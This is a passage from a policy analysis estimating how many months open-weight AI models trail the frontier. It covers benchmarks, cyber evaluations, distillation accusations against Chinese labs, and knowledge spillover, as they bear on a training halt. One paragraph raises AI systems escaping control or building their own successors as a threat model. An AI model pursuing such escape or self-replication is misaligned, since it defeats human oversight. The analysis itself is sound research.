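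CAISI's results also contradict Z.ai's account. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which would put it three weeks to two months behind. On PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old.

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of them. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and that none tested cyber skills, biology or long documents. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

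Tuning models for benchmarks therefore makes the measured lag too short, perhaps by several months. This matters less for harmful uses that resemble the programming tasks in benchmarks, because a model trained hard on such tasks is good at them. It matters more for harmful uses that involve long, unfamiliar work.

### Unreleased models

The other large source of error is that every estimate so far measures how far open-weight models are behind the best public closed models, rather than the best closed models including unreleased ones.

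Claude Mythos Preview indicates how large the error can be. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been using a version since 24 February. Epoch AI has no score for it, so scaling01 converted results from Anthropic's own variant of the index and estimated a score of about 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. GPT-5.5 Pro was the first public model to pass 161, on 23 April. If the February version was already as good as the one Anthropic later described, which is uncertain, the true frontier was two months ahead of the public one.

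Followers also have unreleased models, so it may be wrong to count the full two months in the lag. But a company that publishes its weights has less reason to delay releasing a finished model, and scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing alone may delay American releases by about an extra month. A halt would freeze the frontier at the level of its unreleased models, and followers would have to reach that level without knowing exactly what it was.

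scaling01 also made an explicit forecast of the catch-up time. If trends continued, Moonshot would reach the estimated level of Mythos Preview in late December 2026, 8.6 months after its announcement. The trend line for Chinese models as a group gave 11 months. Both are about twice K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, partly because Mythos was such a large jump.

The forecast may already have proved too slow. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on the index Raschka chose than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about as capable as Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out seven months after Mythos was announced. But this comparison mixes two scales, and Chinese models tend to do better on Artificial Analysis's scales. Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that company's Intelligence Index, which gives more than half the weight to agent work and short programming tasks.

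### Cyber capability

A general index can miss the skill that makes a model dangerous, but several groups have measured the lag in hacking directly. The most detailed work is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It puts the lag at four to seven months, depending on the kind of task.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI estimates that one simulation, with 32 steps and about 20 machines, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and on average got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI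 has only a few such simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underrated them.

Other estimates are close to this. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, which put it four months behind. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The length of task that the best models could complete was also doubling every 5.7 months, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best models could. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on the cyber version of its index.

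A single public benchmark is a poor basis for estimating how far open-weight models are behind, especially when the developer runs the tests. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known vulnerabilities. That put it ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which on its own would suggest no lag. But it was behind both on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a vulnerability into a working attack.

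AISI warns against using its own figure as a forecast. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI has recorded. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57%, GPT-5.5 at 41% and GLM-5.2 at 21%. The horizontal lag, measured in time, is most misleading right after such a jump, because it has barely changed while the gap in capability has grown a great deal.

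### Which estimate fits which danger

The cyber estimates of a four-to-seven-month lag, counted to the day the weights are released, are the right ones for attacks by people using downloaded models. The lower end applies when a model helps with single steps of an attack, and the upper end applies when it carries out the attack alone.

If the fear is that AI systems will escape control or build their own successors, the skills that matter are working independently for long periods and researching unfamiliar problems. No published estimate of the lag measures these skills directly. The private benchmarks and the long attack simulations come closest, and they suggest a lag of seven to ten months, without adjusting for unreleased models. Public benchmarks are the worst guide to these skills because they mostly contain short tasks with computer-checkable answers.

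There is little evidence of how far open-weight models are behind on biological weapons. CAISI recorded how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. On GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. This suggests that open-weight models are close behind in textbook knowledge, but the test does not measure the ability to plan laboratory work.

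### Whether the lag has been stable

The lag has been months long since 2024, but it has varied. Raschka puts it at 71 days at release for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. There is no obvious trend in those numbers.

Over longer periods, the lag has shrunk on some measures and grown on others. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months for models released during most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Across the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards, on both public and private tests. The vertical gap in ECI scores also widened, from 3 points when R1 came out to 10.5 in mid-June 2026, but it halved after Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

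In mid-June, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which was seven months behind the frontier. A month later, Moonshot's K3 had cut the lag to 4.4 months. But Moonshot must already have been well advanced with K3 in June, so open-weight developers' real position had changed much less than the lag between released models. An average lag over a year or more is a safer basis for planning a halt than the lag on any particular day.

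## Whether followers could still learn from halted frontier models

How long followers would take to catch up after a halt depends on how far behind they are and how fast they advance. Their speed depends partly on how much they rely on distillation. American companies and officials spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese developers of relying on it. If the accusations are true, a halt could slow those developers a great deal, though not immediately, because the halted models would still be on sale and could still be distilled.

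### How distillation works

A developer sends a stronger model, the teacher, a large set of questions on the skills it wants its own model to learn, and stores the answers. It discards the bad answers, such as programs that don't work when run, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. The student learns to predict the teacher's words, as it would with any other training text. With enough examples, it begins to handle new questions the way the teacher does.

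Developers can train a model on a small number of another model's answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper model and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Reuters found their paper while reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents on the practice for an article that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026).

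Distillation saves computing because the student model doesn't have to find good answers for itself. A model that learns a hard task by trial and error may fail hundreds of times before it succeeds once, and every attempt uses computing. A teacher model's answer gives the student a successful example straight away.

Followers can also use a teacher without copying its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which would let another model learn from the grades. Developers can also have a teacher write tens of thousands of practice tasks. Either way, the student learns from its own attempts, a method called reinforcement learning.

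A student model can learn only what the teacher's answers show, such as the order of the teacher's steps or when it uses a tool. It doesn't get the teacher's weights, or facts that none of the questions touched on. Because it learns by imitation, it also sees few of its own mistakes and gets little practice at recovering from them, a skill that matters most on long tasks. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argues that a model usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many different settings. A developer that distils therefore still needs chips, practice environments and engineers who can run that training.

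### How much computing it saves

In one of the more informative public experiments, DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked answers from DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on the AIME and MATH competition mathematics problems and the GPQA Diamond science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per word | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
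|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's ability on MATH but very little on GPQA, where guessing among four options earns 25%. This is probably because worked answers show mathematical methods well, while science questions also require factual knowledge, which a small model has little room to store. Even the 32B student is much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters, although it uses only 37 billion of them for any one word.

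The student models did far better than their size would suggest. Matching their scores without distillation would take several times as much pre-training compute on GPQA and orders of magnitude more on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts such large savings because they differ so much between the two benchmarks. It looks instead for students that kept a broad range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet people comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger one only about 56% of the time.

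Epoch AI tentatively infers from this that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin because one case measures a saving in data and the other a saving in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Student models may also perform better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and the mini models are often worse at recalling facts.

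A saving of that size would still matter a good deal to followers. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese open-weight developers, combined. If distillation cut training costs to a third, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could train as if it had three tenths. That would help to explain why followers stay within months of the frontier but have not overtaken it.

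### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic reported the scale of the practice, counting more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Lambert roughly estimates 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI also uses, which gives about 1.5 billion tokens for DeepSeek, 34 billion for Moonshot and 130 billion for MiniMax. DeepSeek's own student models needed about 4 billion. Lambert thinks a collection the size of MiniMax's could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but DeepSeek's would be modest for a company of its size unless DeepSeek collected much more from other American models.

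MiniMax copied almost four times as many answers as Moonshot, yet Moonshot makes the stronger models. Something other than the number of answers copied must explain a good part of the difference between their models.

The accusations against Moonshot became more specific in July, after it announced Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable and had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and that training a frontier model from Fable in 15 days would deserve a Guinness record. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

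Xia seems to count from when Fable 5 returned to the market. The model had first come out in June, before Anthropic switched it off for twenty days, so Moonshot could have queried it for up to about 25 days before announcing K3. That is far too short to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but long enough to add material to a last round of post-training. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Kratsios may be right that Fable's answers went into K3, and Xia may also be right that most of K3 came from elsewhere.

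Moonshot credits the improvement to its own research. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, told reporters on 21 July that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model. He said a new training algorithm gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as older methods get from 40 trillion. Moonshot also says that changes to K3's architecture made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Moonshot could still have used American models' answers in post-training, since better architecture and better examples improve different stages of the work. But even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 publicly, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several outside researchers told the *South China Morning Post*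 that the evidence was lacking.

In a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and repeated the claim that Moonshot had used Fable 5 data to train K3.

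Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. Even so, a list with such mistakes is weak evidence that copying is the core of anyone's strategy.

OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The campaign targeted protected reasoning, the working that a model does before it answers and that OpenAI hides from customers. This working is valuable for training another model because it shows how the original model reached its answer. OpenAI first noticed the activity at the beginning of July, counted 16,000 suspicious prompts on 24 and 25 July, and says it had fully stopped the campaign by 28 July. It says a core group of the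 users worked for Moonshot but published no evidence for this, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. The activity peaked a week after K3's announcement, so most of this material would have been more useful for K3's successor.

The Chinese government rejects the US framing of distillation. In July the commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). After the September advisory it called distillation a common and neutral practice, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. But at private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open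 to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no firm commitment.

How long a halt would protect depends on how much of the followers' progress came from distilling frontier models, and accounts of this conflict. An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

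The official's claim is weaker than it sounds. Z.ai has been gaining about 16 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, while the closed frontier has gained about 14. Distillation could therefore account for the entire narrowing of the gap, roughly two points a year, and still supply only an eighth of Z.ai's progress, though it could also supply far more. If Z.ai lost only that eighth in the lead phase, it would continue at seven eighths of its old speed. In the earlier example, with a four-month lag and six months to the danger level, the halt would then protect for about five months instead of four.

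### What a halt would take away, and when

A halt to training leaves existing models on sale, so a follower could keep distilling from them for most of its progress toward the frozen level. The halt's effect on distillation therefore gives little reason to expect a speed factor much below 1 in the catch-up phase.

A halt might even make it cheaper for followers to learn from frontier models. A company that stops training has spare chips, and Irving's proposal for a unilateral pause would move some of its staff to product work. If the company used the chips to serve more customers at lower prices, followers could afford to ask its models more questions.

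The help would shrink as followers caught up, though. A student model learns most from problems that it fails and its teacher solves. New frontier models keep supplying such problems, but after a halt the student would gradually run out of them. A follower could delay this by learning from several teachers. The American agencies say that Chinese companies try to take the best capabilities of each American model, and a student that combined the strengths of Claude, GPT and Gemini might end up slightly ahead of all three.

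Keeping a frontier model unreleased would lengthen the protection. If a halt froze the frontier at the level of an unreleased model, followers would have no model to learn from in the last stretch of the catch-up phase. The true frontier was about two months ahead of the public one when Anthropic was using Mythos internally in the spring. If followers move at half speed without a model to learn from, those two months of progress would take them four, adding two months to the protection. A company that halted and then sold its best unreleased model to make up for lost growth would remove this extra protection.

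Once frontier models are halted, followers can't collect better answers than existing models can give. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by others.

Followers would still have ways to improve at that point. A halted model could still write practice tasks and mark attempts, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In programming and mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking without a teacher model. Followers have already pulled ahead in some areas. When K3 came out, it became the first open-weight model to take first place on Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models by how well they program web pages. A narrow ranking in a field with quick feedback is the easiest kind to lead, but a model cannot overtake all of its teachers just by copying them.

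Epoch AI's estimate suggests how much followers could lose. Suppose distillation has been cutting their costs to a third, compute is their only limit, and the whole saving disappears at the frozen level. Each further step would then cost three times as much, their speed factor in the lead phase would be a third, and the halt in the earlier example would protect for 16 months. This is close to the worst case for followers, because the saving applies mainly to post-training and some of it would survive. The range from five to 16 months is still wide, almost entirely because the lead phase is uncertain.

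### Withdrawing the models as well

Governments or companies that wanted to slow the catch-up phase too would have to withdraw the halted models so that followers couldn't learn from them. If this halved the followers' speed in that phase, and they moved at half speed in the lead phase either way, the protection in the earlier example would rise from 10 months to 14. The gain is a fixed multiple of the lag, so withdrawal can't add years of protection when followers are only months behind.

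Followers would also keep the answers they had already collected, which they can reuse to train one model after another. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to companies short of computing power because they can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. But a stored answer cannot grade a new attempt by the model being trained, and a collection gathered for last year's model contains many problems that this year's model already solves. MiniMax's rush to query a new Claude model suggests that followers value fresh answers much more than old ones.

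Followers could also still learn from open-weight models, which no one can withdraw. The American agencies list one of OpenAI's open models, GPT-oss-20b, among the models that Moonshot distilled, and any developer can now learn from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open models would help Moonshot's rivals more than Moonshot. They can bring slower followers up to the level of the best follower, but the protection lasts only until the first follower reaches the danger level, and that follower would have no better open model to learn from.

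A complete withdrawal would cut off every paying customer, so companies would probably prefer to restrict access, though their record at this is poor. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so all the Chinese distillation it describes happened despite a ban. The company is developing ways to make answers less useful for training, and the agencies suggest subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. If such measures work, they will slow followers whether or not anyone halts, so their effect shouldn't count as a benefit of the halt.

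The only real withdrawal so far, Anthropic's in June, provides little evidence because OpenAI's and Google's models stayed on sale. K3 came out about two weeks after Fable returned.

### The autumn of 2026

Events in the following months looked like a better test. American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the summer, and Chinese releases then seemed to dry up. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a column from late October, recalls that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google brought out one flagship after another, while from late July Chinese developers released only "Flash" models, built for speed and low cost. Many people concluded at the time that American companies had cut off Chinese developers' means of catching up.

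On 23 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Raschka puts the model about two months behind the public frontier when its weights came out. 佘 calls this the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

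It does count against the strongest version of that idea, in which progress stops as soon as the copying does. It is weak evidence for anything more precise, partly because there was less of a pause than it seemed. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, then announced K3 on 16 July and K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Those gaps are 87 and 99 days, so the supposed pause was only 12 days longer than the previous gap. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had presented GLM-5.3 by August, and Anthropic warned that it rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

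Nobody outside the companies knows how well the defences worked. If OpenAI's account is right, people working for Moonshot were collecting protected reasoning until late July, and answers gathered by then could have been used to train a model announced in October. Some collection may have continued unnoticed afterwards.

Moonshot's explanation doesn't settle the matter. Its announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training compute, and credits the gains to large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If that explanation is complete, it bodes well for Moonshot's prospects in the lead phase, because a model that learns from its own attempts can keep improving without another model to teach it. But reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to grade the attempts, and Anthropic's February accusations were partly that developers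 got both from Claude.

The size of the success also depends on the test. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding more private questions, real software engineering and scientific research. K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth on the old version but came twelfth on the new one, scoring 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, a later release. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, 祁 (2026) thinks the revision exposed a gap that older benchmarks had hidden, and suspects that AI's growing role in AI research is a further reason for the American lead. A model trained on another model's answers would do worst on this kind of unfamiliar work, but so would any model tuned to public benchmarks, whether or not it had learned from another model.

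K3.1 Pro inherited everything that K3 had learned before the defences tightened, so a harder test will come when Moonshot has to train an entirely new model with less access to American ones. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and names both the crackdown on distillation and American chip controls as causes. Because both are tightening at the same time, it will be hard to tell from Moonshot's result which one mattered more.

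## Whether ideas and researchers would still reach followers

A follower with no better model left to copy can still learn how its rivals built theirs. Methods and know-how constantly pass between AI companies, which spares followers a good deal of research. Economists call this spillover. A halt to training would not close the routes by which it happens, but the leaders would stop showing what a stronger model can do, and some of their researchers might look for other work.

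### How ideas leave a company

Published papers are the most open way for ideas to reach followers, but researchers have been sharing less through them. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues followed 42,000 AI researchers through two decades of publication and US employment records, and found that those who moved to industry published less and patented more. The top 1% of company scientists who still publish earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a premium five times as large as in 2001.

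Followers can also learn from a company's products. Anyone can see what a new model does, and its speed gives a rough idea of its size. Conversation can reveal much more. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists 44 ways an outsider could obtain a company's methods. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of somebody's screen may be enough to reveal a valuable technique. The experts consulted for the study thought that every class of adversary, from the least capable to the most, could exploit human weaknesses such as careless talk at conferences.

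*Lock Down the Labs*, a polemical 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, said spies could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that about 85% of the frontier companies' job postings are in San Francisco. That concentration makes it easy for gossip to spread between companies.

Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) points out that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. Knowing which experiments failed is useful too, because a new employer can avoid repeating them.

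Observers disagree about how many valuable secrets the companies have. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that they don't have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind despite less compute and worse data. But the lag would be just as short if the companies had important secrets that leaked within months. Anthropic thinks it has information worth protecting. In the autumn METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much Anthropic's research was speeding up. According to the website Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

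### Knowing that it can be done

Even if a company keeps its method secret, other researchers can learn from its successful product that some method works, and so where to put their effort. Epoch AI likens this proof-of-concept effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first one did.

Suppose a laboratory has ten plausible ideas, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. If it tests them in random order, it will need five and a half months on average to find the one that works. If a rival's product suggests the working idea is one of three, it will need two months on average. It will also be more willing to keep going after the first failure, because it knows there is something to find.

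The protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 is a well-documented case. When DeepMind presented it in late 2020, it disclosed the outline of the design but not the exact architecture or the training method. Within seven months, a small team of academics had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, without those details, which DeepMind published on the same day as the academics published theirs. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% for accuracy on the proteins from the contest that AlphaFold 2 had won, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and it probably took about half as much compute to train.

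Something similar happened with language models after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Within months, several companies had reasoning models of their own, including DeepSeek-R1, which took perhaps a tenth as much training compute as o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. Some of these companies may already have been working on something similar, in which case o1 only confirmed that their approach was promising.

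Followers still need time to use what they learn. Even a follower that understood every new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. Leaders normally use those months to get further ahead, but they would not during a halt.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Algorithmic efficiency improves at two different rates because it is easier to repeat a success than to achieve it first. Frontier efficiency is how fast better methods raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. Catch-up efficiency is how fast the compute needed falls for a level of capability that someone has already reached. It includes everything a follower gains by coming second, such as leaked methods, proofs of concept and the chance to train on a stronger model's answers.

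An analysis from December 2025 put catch-up efficiency at up to about 60-fold a year. It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. For each of a series of scores, it fitted a line through the first model to reach that score and every later model that did so with less compute than any before. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in compute. A weighted average of the slopes was 57-fold, which means that the compute needed halved every two months, while the median was 16-fold.

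For example, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model was more capable, although Alibaba used only about an eleventh of the compute to train it. At that rate, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability would fall 46-fold in a year.

The main objection was that inefficient models inflate the estimate. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 are widely thought to have made up for mediocre methods with enormous compute. If such a model is the first to reach a score, the next competent one looks like a breakthrough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Grok 3's score band about a week later, apparently with far less compute, but methods had not improved that much in a week. When the analyst removed both models, however, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that these two models weren't the main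 cause, but still distrusted a method whose results for individual scores ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold.

Other biases also inflate the 60-fold figure. Newer models are more closely tuned to benchmarks, and reasoning models do more of their computing when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. The analyst forecast 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, and the critic forecast about 13-fold. So 60-fold is best read as a high estimate, and 10- to 20-fold as a reasonable guess.

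Estimates for the frontier are lower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) excludes distilled models and estimates about sixfold a year, though its range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold.

The difference between the two rates suggests how much a follower would slow down once it had nobody to follow. Efficiency gains multiply, so they are easiest to compare by counting how many times the compute needed halves in a year. A 16-fold fall is four halvings, and a sixfold fall is about 2.6. If followers slowed from the higher rate to the lower one on reaching the frozen level, with a fixed supply of chips, their speed factor in the lead phase would be 2.6 ÷ 4, or 0.65. In the earlier example, with a four-month lag and six months to the danger level, the halt would protect for a little over seven months. With the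 60-fold estimate, the speed factor would be 0.44 and the halt would protect for nearly 12 months.

This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different methods and scales. Growth in the followers' own compute would reduce the slowdown. Adding this slowdown to the one from losing distillation would count distillation twice, because catch-up efficiency already includes it.

Researchers also dispute how much methods matter at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attributed 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute, which had grown about 5,000-fold at the top. Methods shared across the industry had made compute only 7.5 times as effective. Methods mattered much more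 below the frontier, where major developers could reach a modest score with a fiftieth of the compute by the end of the period. If that pattern still holds, missing the leaders' new ideas in the lead phase would set followers back less, and their supply of chips would matter more.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, takes nearly the opposite view. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, although the industry's largest training runs had probably passed that mark by 2025. The two sources may disagree partly because Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were new. Kaplan's evidence, which is more recent and comes from inside a leading company, suggests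 that a follower cut off from new methods would lose a good deal.

### What would keep leaking

What the leaders had learned before the halt would still be useful to followers, and it would stop going out of date. A leak normally narrows the gap only for a while, because the leader has moved on by the time the secret reaches a follower, but during a halt each leak would narrow it for good. Followers could also still see from the released models what is possible. Spillover therefore gives little reason to expect followers to slow down before they reach the level where the leaders stopped.

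Beyond that level, the leaders would give followers no new evidence of what is possible, as long as they kept quiet about unreleased models. When OpenAI revealed in September that an unreleased model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, every competitor learned that such a model was possible. Supervising a slowdown could have a similar effect. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the history of their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so that companies could base common limits on it. Followers can't learn methods from these curves, but they can see what others have achieved and when.

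Experiments on small models, which a halt would still allow, could be a larger source of leaks. Anthropic is already in a mild version of this position. It has delayed its next large training run from November 2026 to January but hasn't paused its smaller-scale research. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei expects this research to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". In a long halt, the leaders would accumulate improvements that they could not use on a large model. If those improvements leaked, followers could use them, and the halted companies would be doing part of the followers' research for the lead phase.

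Small experiments might miss the most valuable ideas, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that gains in efficiency depend heavily on scale. An earlier study had estimated that a decade of algorithmic progress raised efficiency 22,000-fold, but for very small models the gain could be as little as 20-fold. Most of the measured gain at large scale came from switching from an older network design to the Transformer, which today's language models use. Researchers confined to small models could overlook the next change of that kind or underestimate its value.

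A halted company could also guard its secrets better than one still racing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues most emphasize compartmentalization, which means limiting each employee to the parts of the work their job requires. The strictest forms restrict travel, remote work and conversation, and would slow research badly. A halted company can tolerate that delay more easily.

### Where the researchers would go

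Anthropic has begun, on a small scale, to reassign its researchers as Irving proposes for a unilateral pause. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), it had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build its models, to alignment, security and related work, and by the end of November it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. But Anthropic planned a delay of only about six weeks, and people who would accept a new assignment for that long might refuse one during an indefinite halt.

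Pay would keep many researchers from leaving for China. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The best-known researchers can earn more than $30 million, and Meta has reportedly offered packages of $100 million to people at OpenAI. Chinese developers would struggle to match that pay because, Epoch AI estimates, the six leading ones together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

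However, some of that pay exists only because of the race. A company that believes it is competing for an enormous prize will pay a great deal for a slightly better researcher. If the race stopped, companies would have much less reason to offer such salaries, and followers could hire the same people for less.

Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Higher pay is probably one reason, and the chance to work on the strongest models is presumably another. A halt would remove the second reason, because anyone who still wanted to train a model stronger than today's best would have to do it at a follower.

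A few dozen recruits from a frontier company could make a difference to a company the size of Moonshot, which has about 300 staff, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026). They would know which experiments had failed, and a developer short of chips gains most from not repeating them. That knowledge would help mainly up to the frozen level. After that, the recruits would still have good judgement about what to try, but fewer chips to try it on than in their old jobs.

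Chinese developers don't seem to depend on such recruits. Wu and colleagues collected job postings from six Chinese companies, which asked for 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at American laboratories. Among postings that gave a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. Nearly a fifth of the open engineering jobs were for students and new graduates, and DeepSeek's chief executive says the company "hires on ability, not experience". Followers can evidently make progress with young staff, though they may hire graduates partly because they can't afford veterans. MiniMax also had 16 openings in San Francisco, though not necessarily in research, so an American researcher there might be able to join a Chinese developer without moving.

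Researchers who didn't want to work for a Chinese company or move to China could join or found an open-weight developer elsewhere. People have already moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models' weights. A new company would also need chips.

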